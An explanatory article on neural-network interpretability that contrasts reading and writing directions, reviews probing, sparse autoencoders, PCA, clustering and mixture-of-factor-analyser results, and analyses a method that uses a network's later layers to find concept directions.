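# Using a Network's Later Weights to Find the Internal Directions It Relies On

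## Directions that are written and directions that are read

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using learned weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting list is the layer's activation for a given input. Researchers treat activations as vectors, since a list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per number. An image classifier typically has one such vector, called a patch embedding, for each cell of a coarse grid over the image. A language model has one for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

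Interpretability researchers try to work out what these vectors represent. Many human concepts ("sky", "boat", "this statement is true") seem to correspond to directions in the space, with an activation lying further along a direction when the input contains more of the concept. Most methods for finding such directions use only activations gathered over many inputs. A smaller group also uses the weights of the later layers. Together those layers form the downstream network, a function from activations to the output, which determines which directions can affect that output.

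### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts are directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one formal version, in which each concept C_i has a vector c_i and the activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts it encodes, h = c_1 + … + c_n. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman".

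Much of the evidence comes from probing. A researcher labels inputs by whether they contain a concept, then trains a classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label from the activation. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the activations contain the information in an accessible form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much a probe's accuracy can depend on the choice of concept. Linear probes on a network trained on records of Othello games were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling "my" stones from "your" stones.

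A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained, without labels, to reconstruct activations from a large dictionary of features while keeping only a few of them active at a time. Each feature has a reading direction, which determines how active it is on a given input, and a writing direction, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction in proportion to that activity.

To steer a model, a researcher changes an activation while the model runs, either by adding a multiple of some direction or by scaling the activation's existing component along it, and watches the output. In a well-known result from 2024, also in the survey, researchers turned up an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge.

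The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has counterexamples. Some language models place the days of the week around a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim can be tested only for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset. They also found 612 papers that had mentioned the hypothesis by name by December 2025, and a substantial share of these cite it to justify linear tools without testing it. Methods that search for directions also assume that the features they look for are directions. If a model represents a concept as a circle, a single direction can capture only one projection of it.

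### Why one concept needs two directions

The sum above describes how concepts get into an activation. Reading a concept back out is a separate problem, and it generally requires a different direction from the one used to write it.

The standard model for this has two ingredients:

x = a·s + b·d

Here x is the activation, s is the concept's writing direction and a is the amount of the concept present. The vector d is the direction of some other variation, called the distractor, and b is its amount, which varies independently of a. The analysis began in brain imaging with *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), which gives an example with two measurement channels. The first picks up a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and the second picks up the heartbeat alone. Subtracting the second channel from the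 first recovers the brain signal.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, carried the model over to neural networks, with the same geometry. Let s = (1,0) and d = (1,1), so that x = (a+b, b). Projecting x onto s gives a+b, the concept mixed with the distractor. Projecting x onto (1,-1) gives (a+b) − b = a, exactly the quantity wanted. In general, for a reading direction w,

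w·x = a(w·s) + b(w·d)

and this equals a for every input only if w·d = 0 and w·s = 1. With these numbers the only solution is w = (1,-1), at 45 degrees to s. It gives the second coordinate as much weight as the first, although the second coordinate contains nothing of the concept.

Kindermans and colleagues point out that w depends more on d than on s. When d rotates, w has to rotate with it to stay perpendicular, whereas in two dimensions a change in s requires only a new length or sign for w. The reading direction therefore depends largely on what else is in the activations. It coincides with the writing direction when the unrelated variation is noise of equal strength in every direction, because then there is no structured distractor to cancel.

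The effect also appears with less tidy numbers. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the first of two correlated channels. That channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label. The best linear classifier raises the correlation to 0.92 by weighting the second channel twice as heavily as the first, even though the second channel alone has essentially no correlation with the label (0.04). Anyone who took large weights as a sign of where the signal is would pick the wrong channel.

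The difference matters when someone wants to change an activation rather than just measure it. Moving x along s raises a and leaves b alone. Moving x along the reading direction w changes both, because (1,-1) = 2s − d. One step adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of the distractor, so any resulting change in the output could be due to either.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, accordingly use the two directions for different tasks in image networks. They use the reading direction to locate a concept in an image. Projecting each patch embedding onto it and comparing the result with a threshold gives a concept detector, which marks the patches that contain, say, sky or fur. They use the writing direction to test how the prediction responds when there is more or less of the concept. Real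 activations hold many concepts at once, so they extend the model to x = Sα + Dβ + c, where the columns of S are the writing directions of all the concepts, the columns of D span the distractors, and c is a constant offset. A detector for one concept then has to cancel the other concepts as well as the distractors.

Trained networks show the same split. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) inserted artificial concepts into image datasets, such as a printed timestamp on some photographs of melanomas. They could then compare the same image with and without the concept, and they took the average difference in activations as the concept's true direction. They estimated this direction in two ways. The first used the weights of a linear classifier, which give a reading direction. The second used the covariance between activations and labels, which estimates the writing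 direction and for yes/no labels reduces to the difference between the two class means. At all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, on three datasets, the covariance estimate was closer to the true direction, while the classifier separated the classes better. The covariance estimate's advantage is partly built in, since an average of with-minus-without differences is closely related to a difference of means, but the method did not guarantee that the better detector would point in a different direction.

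In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous family of directions, ranging from a classifier-like direction adjusted for covariance to the plain difference of means. They tested each one as a probe and as a steering direction in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, comparing steering effects at an equal side effect on neutral text. A classifier-like direction was the best probe. Given one example with the concept and one without, it scored the right one higher 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the difference of means. When used to steer truthfulness, it moved the model's answers only 21–64% as far as the difference of means did, but it steered sentiment about as well. The best probe was never the best steering direction at the main layer, but how much steering effect was lost by using it varied greatly with the concept.

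### What the later weights add

So far the concept was known in advance, but often a researcher has only a set of activations and wants to know which directions are worth looking at. A common first step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to it, and so on.

Take an activation with two uncorrelated coordinates, u₁ with variance 100 and u₂ with variance 1, and let the rest of the network compute

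output = 3·u₂

PCA ranks u₁ first, with 100/101 of the total variance, or 99%, and u₂ last, with 1%. Ablation means removing a component from the activation, by setting it to zero or to its average, and letting the rest of the network run as usual. Ablating u₁ leaves the output unchanged on every input, while ablating u₂ makes the output constant.

A better statistic of the activations would not fix this. If the later weights were (3,0) instead of (0,3), the activations would be exactly the same, but the ranking by importance would be reversed. Telling the two cases apart requires the weights.

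Training may not produce a network as extreme as this example, but a milder version does occur. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two features of its input, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one, and got both right on every held-out example. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. The network's final step was a linear classification for both features, yet the leading principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and little sign of the hard one. The high-variance feature does matter to the output here, but variance understates how much the hard feature matters.

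SAEs share some of the problem. Their training objective penalises squared reconstruction error, and *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) notes that such an objective favours high-variance features and may neglect others that are important to the computation. In transformer language models, a few large "rogue" dimensions can dominate measures of similarity between activations. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that these dimensions respond especially to full stops and to the first position in the text, which are only a small part of what a language model has learned to represent.

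The later weights alone do not determine the writing direction. Suppose the downstream network computes w·x with w = (1,-1). Then w is a reading direction, but the writing direction s could be (1,0), (2,1), (0,-1) or any other vector satisfying w·s = 1. The data determine which of these the concept moves along, as Kindermans and colleagues stress for linear models. Finding both directions therefore requires both activations and weights. In a deep network, the downstream function is also nonlinear, so no single vector w summarises it for all inputs.

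### Presence, sensitivity and use

Claims that a network "represents" a concept run together three things that can come apart.

The weakest claim is presence, which means that the activations contain the information. A probe tests this, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that probing alone does not show whether the model depends on the information for its decisions. In the two-coordinate example, a probe would recover u₁ perfectly.

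The downstream network is sensitive to a direction if its output changes when the activation moves along that direction. For small movements, sensitivity is the dot product of the direction and the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a widely used test for image classifiers, computes the fraction of images containing a concept for which this product is positive.

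The test can give a wrong answer when it uses the reading direction. In the earlier example, s = (1,0) and d = (1,1). Suppose the output is the second coordinate, which equals b, the heartbeat. Its gradient is (0,1). The product of this gradient with the writing direction is 0, which is correct because the concept has no influence on the output. The product with the reading direction (1,-1) is −1, so a researcher would wrongly report that the concept lowers the output. Pahde and colleagues raise this objection to the usual practice of running TCAV with classifier weights.

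The strongest claim is that the network uses a direction. This requires that variation along the direction on real inputs carries the concept and changes the output through the named computation. Sensitivity alone does not establish use. If we add a third coordinate to the earlier example that is zero on every real input, and give it a weight of 5, the output is more sensitive to this coordinate than to any other, but the network never uses it. Steering can mislead in the same way when it pushes an activation to places that no real input reaches. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and they tie use to an intervention that produces the corresponding change in the output. Researchers dispute whether an intervention can ever establish the full claim.

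Probes can miss information that a network uses and find information that it doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, a type of image network, that count objects. Researchers replaced activations from one image with those from another, a technique called patching. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for image regions that showed objects changed the answer, though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for these regions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

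In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap feature by feature in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer true/false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each feature's writing direction aligned with a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to the feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, where chance would give fewer than one. They then ablated features by subtracting their contribution from the activation. Ablating features that were high in both rankings flipped the answer on 13–27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating an equal number that were high only in the probe ranking flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

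This result comes from one probe at one layer of one model, and the gap shrinks to 12.2% against 8.5% when the rankings use one half of the data and the ablations use the other. Part of the gap comes from ranking by alignment alone, which ignores how active a feature is on real inputs. Features selected by a method that took activity into account flipped 17.6% of answers when ablated, nearly three times as many as the features best aligned with the probe.

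## What activations alone leave undecided

PCA's trouble with u₁ and u₂ extends to the other standard methods for finding directions without labels. Each method takes activations x₁, …, x_N from one layer. It looks for a matrix D, called the dictionary, and a vector of coefficients zᵢ for each activation that together keep the reconstruction error small:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − D zᵢ‖²

The methods differ in which dictionaries and coefficients they allow.

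| Method | Restriction | A column of D is |
|---|---|---|
| PCA (after subtracting the mean) | fewer columns than dimensions, any coefficients | a principal component |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | no negative numbers in D or z | a part that can be added but never subtracted |
| k-means | one coefficient equals 1, the rest 0 | the centre of a cluster |
| SAE | few nonzero coefficients, usually many more columns than dimensions | a writing direction |

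*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard SAE loss as the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The SAE has its own weights, but the loss uses nothing from the model except x.

So the later weights appear in none of these objectives, and the earlier weights matter only because they produce x. If two networks differ only after the layer under study, as in the example with output weights (0,3) and (3,0), each method returns the same directions for both when run with the same random seed. Errors of equal length also add the same amount to the sum whatever their direction, even if the output is very sensitive to changes in one direction and unaffected by changes in another.

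In a real network, though, training adjusts all the layers together, so the early layers tend to produce what the later layers can use. The activations are therefore indirect evidence about the later weights, and only experiments can show how good that evidence is.

Training on the same activations can produce different SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

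### Clusters in a language model

A k-means experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, shows how much structure the simplest of these objectives can find. The researcher collected nearly 25 million activations at layer 20 from 50,000 documents and fitted 64 clusters to a sample of one million. He then split every cluster in two in each of five rounds, ending with 2,048 clusters.

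Many of the first 64 clusters had an obvious theme, such as verbs, place names or biomedical terms. Two further splits divided a cluster of nouns into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Other splits had no clear meaning. For example, splitting the verb cluster left "is", "was" and "are" on both sides.

To measure coherence, the researcher gave a second language model two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and the other with one snippet from each of 20 different clusters. Over 500 trials, the second model picked the single-cluster set about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% when the sets came from the 65,536 features of an SAE. This comparison is biased in the clusters' favour. With 64 clusters, the 20 snippets were the most typical of roughly 161,000 candidates, whereas an average SAE feature had only about 39 candidates, so its 20 included many weak examples.

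A cluster that seems coherent to a reader may not be useful to the model, so the experiment also included a patching test. The researcher replaced the activation at a prompt's last token with one that lay in the direction of a cluster's centre from the dataset mean, at the same distance from the mean as the original. One prompt ended in the Java code "import java". Without a patch, the model continued with a name from the java package, but after a patch from a cluster of "org" tokens, it continued with a name from the org package. In another case, a patch from a cluster of sentence-ending full stops made the model start a new sentence in the middle of an old one.

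A change in output after such a patch is weak evidence by itself. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the output is 3·u₂. If u₁ and u₂ are independent and normally distributed around zero, k-means with two clusters separates the activations by the sign of u₁, with centres at about (8, 0) and (−8, 0). Patching in either centre sets the output to zero, which changes it on almost every input, even though the sign of u₁ has no effect on the output.

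The Qwen patches did better than this, because the new text suited the cluster. But these are two examples, with no measured success rate. The patch also replaces the entire activation, so we can't tell which part of the vector made the difference. Copying in a real activation from an "org" token would probably have worked too, without any clustering.

### Features of the data and features of the model

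Some researchers argue that methods of this kind are likely to find features of the activations, when the goal is to find features of the model. Features of the activations are whatever describes their distribution compactly. Features of the model are the variables that its own computation works with. The argument has four premises:

1. Decomposing one layer's activations in isolation describes the statistical structure of those activations.
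2. Some of that structure comes from the data, and the model makes no use of it.
3. Some of the structure of the model's computation does not show up in the statistics of any one layer.
4. To understand a model is to describe it in terms of the variables its computation uses.

If all four premises hold, a method needs information about the later computation when it chooses features, not only when someone interprets them afterwards. Premise 1 is close to true by definition, given the objectives above, and premise 4 states a purpose. The disagreement is mostly about how often premises 2 and 3 matter in real networks.

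An example for premise 2 is a small model that processes two inputs, x and y, separately. Suppose the points (x, y) in the training data always fall on some complicated curve. The model never uses this regularity, but its activations will still lie on a curve, and a good description of the activations will include that curve. Real data contain far more such regularities than a model of limited size could learn to use.

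In a related example, activations trace a curve through ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 features might cut the curve into 500 short segments, while the model's later layers use 100 directions, spaced closely along the stretches that matter for the task and widely elsewhere. Both dictionaries fit the curve, and the curve alone doesn't show which stretches need finer division.

For premise 3, take a model that represents red and blue squares and circles. Let c be the direction for red and s the direction for square, perpendicular and of length 1, so that a red square has the activation c + s. Suppose also that later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE can describe the red square in two ways:

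- with two features, c and s, each with coefficient 1, for a penalty of 2λ;
- with a single "red square" feature, (c + s)/√2, with coefficient √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

An SAE can represent a coloured shape with one combined feature or with separate features for colour and shape. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the combined feature has a lower loss because the sparsity penalty is smaller when only one feature is active. The same holds for the other three combinations, so an SAE with four features will learn the four coloured shapes instead of the two variables.

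Sparsity can also favor separate features. If three items are active at once in each of two groups, a dictionary with one feature for each pair of items, one from each group, needs nine active features, while a dictionary with one feature for each item needs six. The SAE then tends towards the separate features. In either case, the SAE matches the model only if the model's later layers happen to use the sparser description.

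The computation itself can also leave structure behind that nothing uses. Suppose a layer has three neurons, each of which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line: h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1) and h₃ = max(0, x − 2). The next layer computes

h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃

which equals x² for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only direction that matters downstream is (1, 2, 2). If the four inputs are equally common, the first principal component is roughly (1, 0.74, 0.33) and accounts for 95% of the variance. It gives most weight to h₁, which the output weights least, and it lies about 36 degrees from the direction the network reads. The gradient of the output with respect to the activations is (1, 2, 2) on every input.

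In this example, the next layer's weights are enough to find the answer. That is harder in a large layer that computes, say, 80,000 such functions with 40,000 neurons, because the functions must share neurons and their subspaces overlap. A decomposition could then return many directions that look related to some task, even though few of them align with anything the next layer reads.

Other researchers reply that a combined feature does little harm. They argue that someone who knows how "red square" and "red circle" each affect the output can work out the effect of "red", and that a description in human terms is valuable even if the model divides things up differently. Proponents answer that the same argument would justify using individual neurons, which represent the activations with no error. In their view, the purpose of a decomposition is to find the division that makes the computation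 simple.

Another reply is to find features first, then steer or ablate them and see how the output changes. This catches features the model doesn't use. It is worse at distinguishing a feature the model uses from a similar direction, because moving an activation along either will have much the same effect.

Looking at activations from more layers doesn't always help either. If the next layer simply rotates the activations, an unused curve in the data survives the rotation, and a method trained on both layers will find it in both. Critics add that weights alone are also insufficient, because a researcher can know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still need data to learn what A and B are. The argument therefore supports using weights together with activations, as did the geometry of reading and writing directions. Its proponents accept that activation-only methods may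 still be a useful first step.

### SAEs on untrained networks

If SAE features reflected what a model had learned, an SAE trained on an untrained model ought to give much worse ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

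- the normal trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token at the input and output) left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

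For each SAE they sampled 100 features. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. In the largest model, the accuracy curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Standard measures of reconstruction were broadly similar too. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

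Features from the randomised models mostly responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". A token always enters the network as the same vector, so it leaves a recognisable trace even after many random transformations. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying by any matrix W gives WDz, a sparse sum of different directions with the same coefficients. The SAE can recover those coefficients even if the network performs no learned computation.

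Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features, but stayed low in randomised models. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. The result therefore counts against using average interpretability scores as evidence, and they say explicitly that they don't claim SAEs miss what training adds. It also covers only one model family, and they mention earlier work in which SAEs did much better on trained chess-playing models than on random ones.

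The control is about learning, which is related to use but different from it. A random network also has later layers, and its output responds to changes in its activations, though the output is worthless. Korznikov and colleagues came closer to the question of use by keeping the trained language model and randomizing parts of the SAE instead. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One version of the SAE froze its writing directions at random values. Another let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

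They scored these SAEs on RAVEL, a benchmark of causal edits. A typical edit transfers some of the features active on "Tokyo" to "Paris", and is meant to make the model place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speaking French. Ordinary SAEs of one common type scored about 0.72–0.74 out of 1. SAEs with fully random writing directions scored 0.57–0.62. The partly frozen SAEs matched or beat the ordinary ones, reaching 0.78 at the least sparse setting.

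The partly frozen result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, that allows a good deal of learning. The fully random SAEs are a fairer test, and the trained SAEs clearly outperformed them. Random directions still achieved most of the trained SAEs' score because the benchmark trains a mask to choose which of the SAE's 73,728 features to transfer, and with that many to choose from, some combination will make a passable edit.

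### An activation-only method that does better

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), extends k-means by giving each cluster a shape as well as a centre. An activation in cluster k is modelled as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the cluster's centre, the columns of Wₖ span a small subspace (ten dimensions in their main models) along which members of the cluster vary, and ε is noise. Training adjusts the centres and subspaces to make the observed activations as probable as possible. The later weights play no part in this objective either.

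Shafran and colleagues tested whether the resulting pieces could locate variables that a model is known to use. Three of the four tasks come from RAVEL and concern a city's continent, country and language. The fourth, MCQA, concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Scores are percentages. The last column gives scores for distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns its directions by testing how swapping them changes the model's answers.

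| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

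MFA beat the SAEs in all eight comparisons and slightly outperformed DAS on the continent task. Part of its lead over the SAEs may come from the training data, because Shafran and colleagues fitted these MFAs to the benchmark's own training examples. A single factor analyser, with no clusters, did just as well as MFA on the RAVEL tasks, but the clusters were essential on MCQA, where a single analyser reached only about 35% in both models.

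To test steering, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way towards a cluster's centre, (1 − α)x + αμ, and had a language model rate the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. The median score was roughly double that of SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, with layer 8 of Llama as an exception. Prompting and a supervised steering method both did better than MFA and SAE features. The SAE test adds a direction, while the MFA test moves the activation towards a place where real activations are found. That may help keep the text fluent, though they attribute most of MFA's advantage over SAE features to the concept ratings.

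These results are evidence against any strong claim that activations alone cannot yield the variables a model uses. They also suggest that lack of access to the weights doesn't fully explain the SAEs' poor results. SAEs assume that every activation is a sum of a few global directions, and a method with a different assumption did better from the same kind of information.

The localisation scores also depend on the later layers, however. The activations supplied a good set of candidates, but a supervised mask selected which MFA components to use, as with the SAEs, and training such a mask means running the later layers to see which components change the answer. DAS, which uses the later layers to form the directions themselves, scored 12 points higher than MFA on MCQA in Gemma and 21 points higher in Llama. But DAS also learns its directions from labelled examples, so the gap can't be credited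 to the later layers alone. A cleaner comparison would need a method that uses the later layers to shape its directions but doesn't require the concept to be specified in advance.

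## Uncertainty Region Alignment, which lets the later layers guide the search

Doumanoglou and colleagues find their concept detectors by clustering patch embeddings, with losses that favour assigning each patch firmly to a few detectors. They then estimate each concept's writing direction from the patches its detector marks as positive, and call the estimate a signal vector. Both steps use only activations, so a cluster can satisfy the losses whether or not the later layers respond to it. Uncertainty Region Alignment is an additional loss, computed by running the later layers during the search.

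The downstream network is hard to use before anyone knows what the directions mean, because researchers do not know what change in the output to look for. If a direction stands for sky, for example, more sky in a patch might support the class "beach", count against "corridor" and make no difference to "bakery".

Doumanoglou and colleagues address this problem with a hypothesis about representations that are ambiguous about every concept at once, neither clearly containing nor clearly lacking any of them. Nothing in such a representation favors one class over another, so the classifier's prediction should be as uncertain as possible. Checking this requires no concept names or class labels.

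The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the class probabilities:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

H is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The maximum is 0.693 nats for two classes and 5.90 nats for the 365 scene classes of Places365, the dataset used to train one of the networks studied.

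### The algorithm

Detector i has a reading direction wᵢ and a threshold bᵢ, and it is uncertain about a patch x when wᵢ·x = bᵢ. The points that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. The detectors' uncertainty region is the set of points where all these hyperplanes meet. The network's uncertainty region is the set of representations for which every class is equally likely. The loss is lower when the detectors' uncertainty region lies inside the network's.

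Let the columns of W be the reading directions and let b be the list of thresholds. One training step then goes as follows:

1. For every patch in an image, compute Wᵀx − b, the amounts by which the patch exceeds or falls short of each threshold.
2. Subtract a shift dx from the patch so that all these amounts become zero.
3. Apply the layer's activation function to the result. This is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so keeps the input to the next layer in its normal range.
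4. Run the downstream network, f⁺, on the shifted patches and compute the entropy of its output.
5. Adjust the detectors to raise that entropy, leaving the network's own weights fixed.

The loss is the negative entropy averaged over images, −E[H(f⁺(X′))], where X′ is the whole shifted representation of an image.

When there are fewer detectors than dimensions, many different shifts would make every detector undecided. Doumanoglou and colleagues try two. The unconstrained shift is the shortest one:

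dx = (Wᵀ)⁺(Wᵀx − b)

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse that also works for matrices that aren't square. The constrained shift may only move the patch along the writing directions, as estimated by the signal vectors in the columns of Ŝ:

dx = Ŝ(WᵀŜ)⁺(Wᵀx − b)

The earlier heartbeat example shows why this matters. The concept's writing direction was (1,0), the distractor's direction was (1,1), and the correct reading direction was (1,−1). The patch x = (3, 0.5) contains 2.5 units of the concept and 0.5 of the distractor, so with a threshold of 1 it is 1.5 over. Both shifts reduce the concept to 1 unit. The unconstrained shift moves the patch to (2.25, 1.25), which also raises the distractor to 1.25 units. The constrained shift moves it to (1.5, 0.5), which leaves the distractor at 0.5. The constrained shift moves the patch further (1.5 against about 1.06),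 but it changes only the concept, provided the signal vector is accurate.

On real image classifiers, training starts by learning the detectors with the unconstrained loss, then drops some restrictions on the detectors and continues. Next, it computes the signal vectors. Only the last stage uses the constrained version, and it adjusts the detectors and signal vectors together. A constrained run on these networks therefore refines directions that the unconstrained loss has already influenced.

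### A worked example

For example, a downstream network might have two classes whose logits (the scores that become probabilities) are the two coordinates of the activation x. For x = (3, 0.5), the network gives the first class a probability of 92%, and the entropy of the class probabilities is 0.269 nats.

Suppose the two detectors use the directions (1,0) and (0,1), each with a threshold of 1. The only point where both are exactly at their thresholds is (1,1). The shift moves x there, the logits are equal, and the entropy is 0.693, the maximum. If the thresholds are 1 and 0 instead, x moves to (1,0), where the first class has a probability of 73% and the entropy is 0.582. Training would therefore move the two thresholds closer together.

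Thresholds of 0 and 0, or 10 and 10, also give the maximum. In this example the loss requires only that the thresholds be equal, whatever their common value.

The ReLU can also separate the two uncertainty regions. With thresholds of 1 and −1, the shift sends x to (1,−1), which the ReLU turns into (1,0). The second detector's score is now one unit above its threshold, so its output is no longer uncertain. The network's entropy therefore comes from a slightly different point than the one the hypothesis concerns. Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge this difference and allow for it when they use the directions to explain single predictions.

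In practice they don't move patches all the way. They use

x′ = x − κ·dx

with κ drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.5, because they observed better results that way. With both thresholds at 1, the example patch goes to (2.8, 0.55) for κ = 0.1 and to (2, 0.75) for κ = 0.5, with entropies of 0.315 and 0.530. The prediction becomes gradually less certain on the way to the ambiguous point.

Partial shifts also change which thresholds give a low loss. With thresholds of 0 and 2.5, the ambiguous point becomes (0, 2.5), where the network assigns 92% probability to the second class, so these detectors violate the hypothesis badly. But half the shift takes x to (1.5, 1.5), where the entropy is at its maximum, so for this one image the loss at κ = 0.5 is lower with the bad thresholds than with the good ones. Images of the second class pull the thresholds the other way, so some of the effect should cancel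 in a balanced dataset. Still, the loss used in training is only loosely tied to the hypothesis that motivates it.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

If the first detector keeps its reading direction (1,0) and threshold 1, and the second has direction (0.6, 0.8) and threshold 1.4, the point (1,1) satisfies both equations, since 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. So x again goes to (1,1), and the entropy is again 0.693.

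The two sets of detectors classify x differently. The direction (0,1) gives it a score of 0.5, below the threshold of 1, so the second concept is absent. The direction (0.6, 0.8) gives it a score of 2.2, above its threshold of 1.4, so the second concept is present. The loss is the same for both sets on every patch.

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. If the reading directions are linearly independent, (Wᵀ)⁺ equals W(WᵀW)⁻¹, and the unconstrained shift is

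dx = W(WᵀW)⁻¹(Wᵀx − b)

Now replace the detectors with mixtures of themselves. Choose any invertible matrix M, and use WM in place of W and Mᵀb in place of b. The new shift is

WM(MᵀWᵀWM)⁻¹(MᵀWᵀx − Mᵀb) = WM·M⁻¹(WᵀW)⁻¹(Mᵀ)⁻¹·Mᵀ(Wᵀx − b) = W(WᵀW)⁻¹(Wᵀx − b)

M cancels. The full shift projects x onto the nearest point where all the hyperplanes meet. This projection depends only on the space the reading directions span and on where their hyperplanes intersect. Partial shifts and the ReLU don't help, because both start from the same dx. This follows from the formulas, but Doumanoglou and colleagues don't report it.

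The loss can constrain only where the detectors' hyperplanes meet, which leaves much about the detectors undetermined. A set of 448 detectors in a 512-dimensional layer, one of the sizes tested, has 229,824 adjustable numbers (448 directions with 512 entries each, plus 448 thresholds), but 29,120 numbers, about 13% as many, are enough to specify where the hyperplanes meet. When there are as many independent detectors as dimensions, the hyperplanes meet at a single point. A full shift then sends every patch of every image to that point, and the loss can constrain only its 512 coordinates.

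The constrained version is a little more sensitive to the individual detectors. M also cancels there if Ŝ stays the same, but changing the detectors changes which patches count as positive, and so the signal vectors. This indirect effect disappears when there are as many detectors as dimensions, because all detectors are then undecided at only one point and every shift has to end there. The two versions then become the same loss, as long as the reading directions and the signal vectors are each independent.

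The clustering losses therefore have to determine the individual directions. In the example, the choice between (0,1) and (0.6, 0.8) depends on which separates the patches more cleanly. The downstream network can affect that choice only by changing the space and the intersection that all the detectors share. The overall objective combines a sparsity loss (coefficient 2.6) with the alignment loss (coefficient 0.25), while five other losses must stay within set limits.

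### When only a linear layer follows

Doumanoglou and colleagues apply the method at the last convolutional layer of five image classifiers. In most of these, little of the network is left after that point. The patches are averaged into one vector x̄, and a linear layer turns the average into logits:

ℓₖ = vₖ·x̄ + cₖ

where vₖ is the weight vector of class k and cₖ is a constant. (VGG16, in its standard form, has several fully connected layers instead.)

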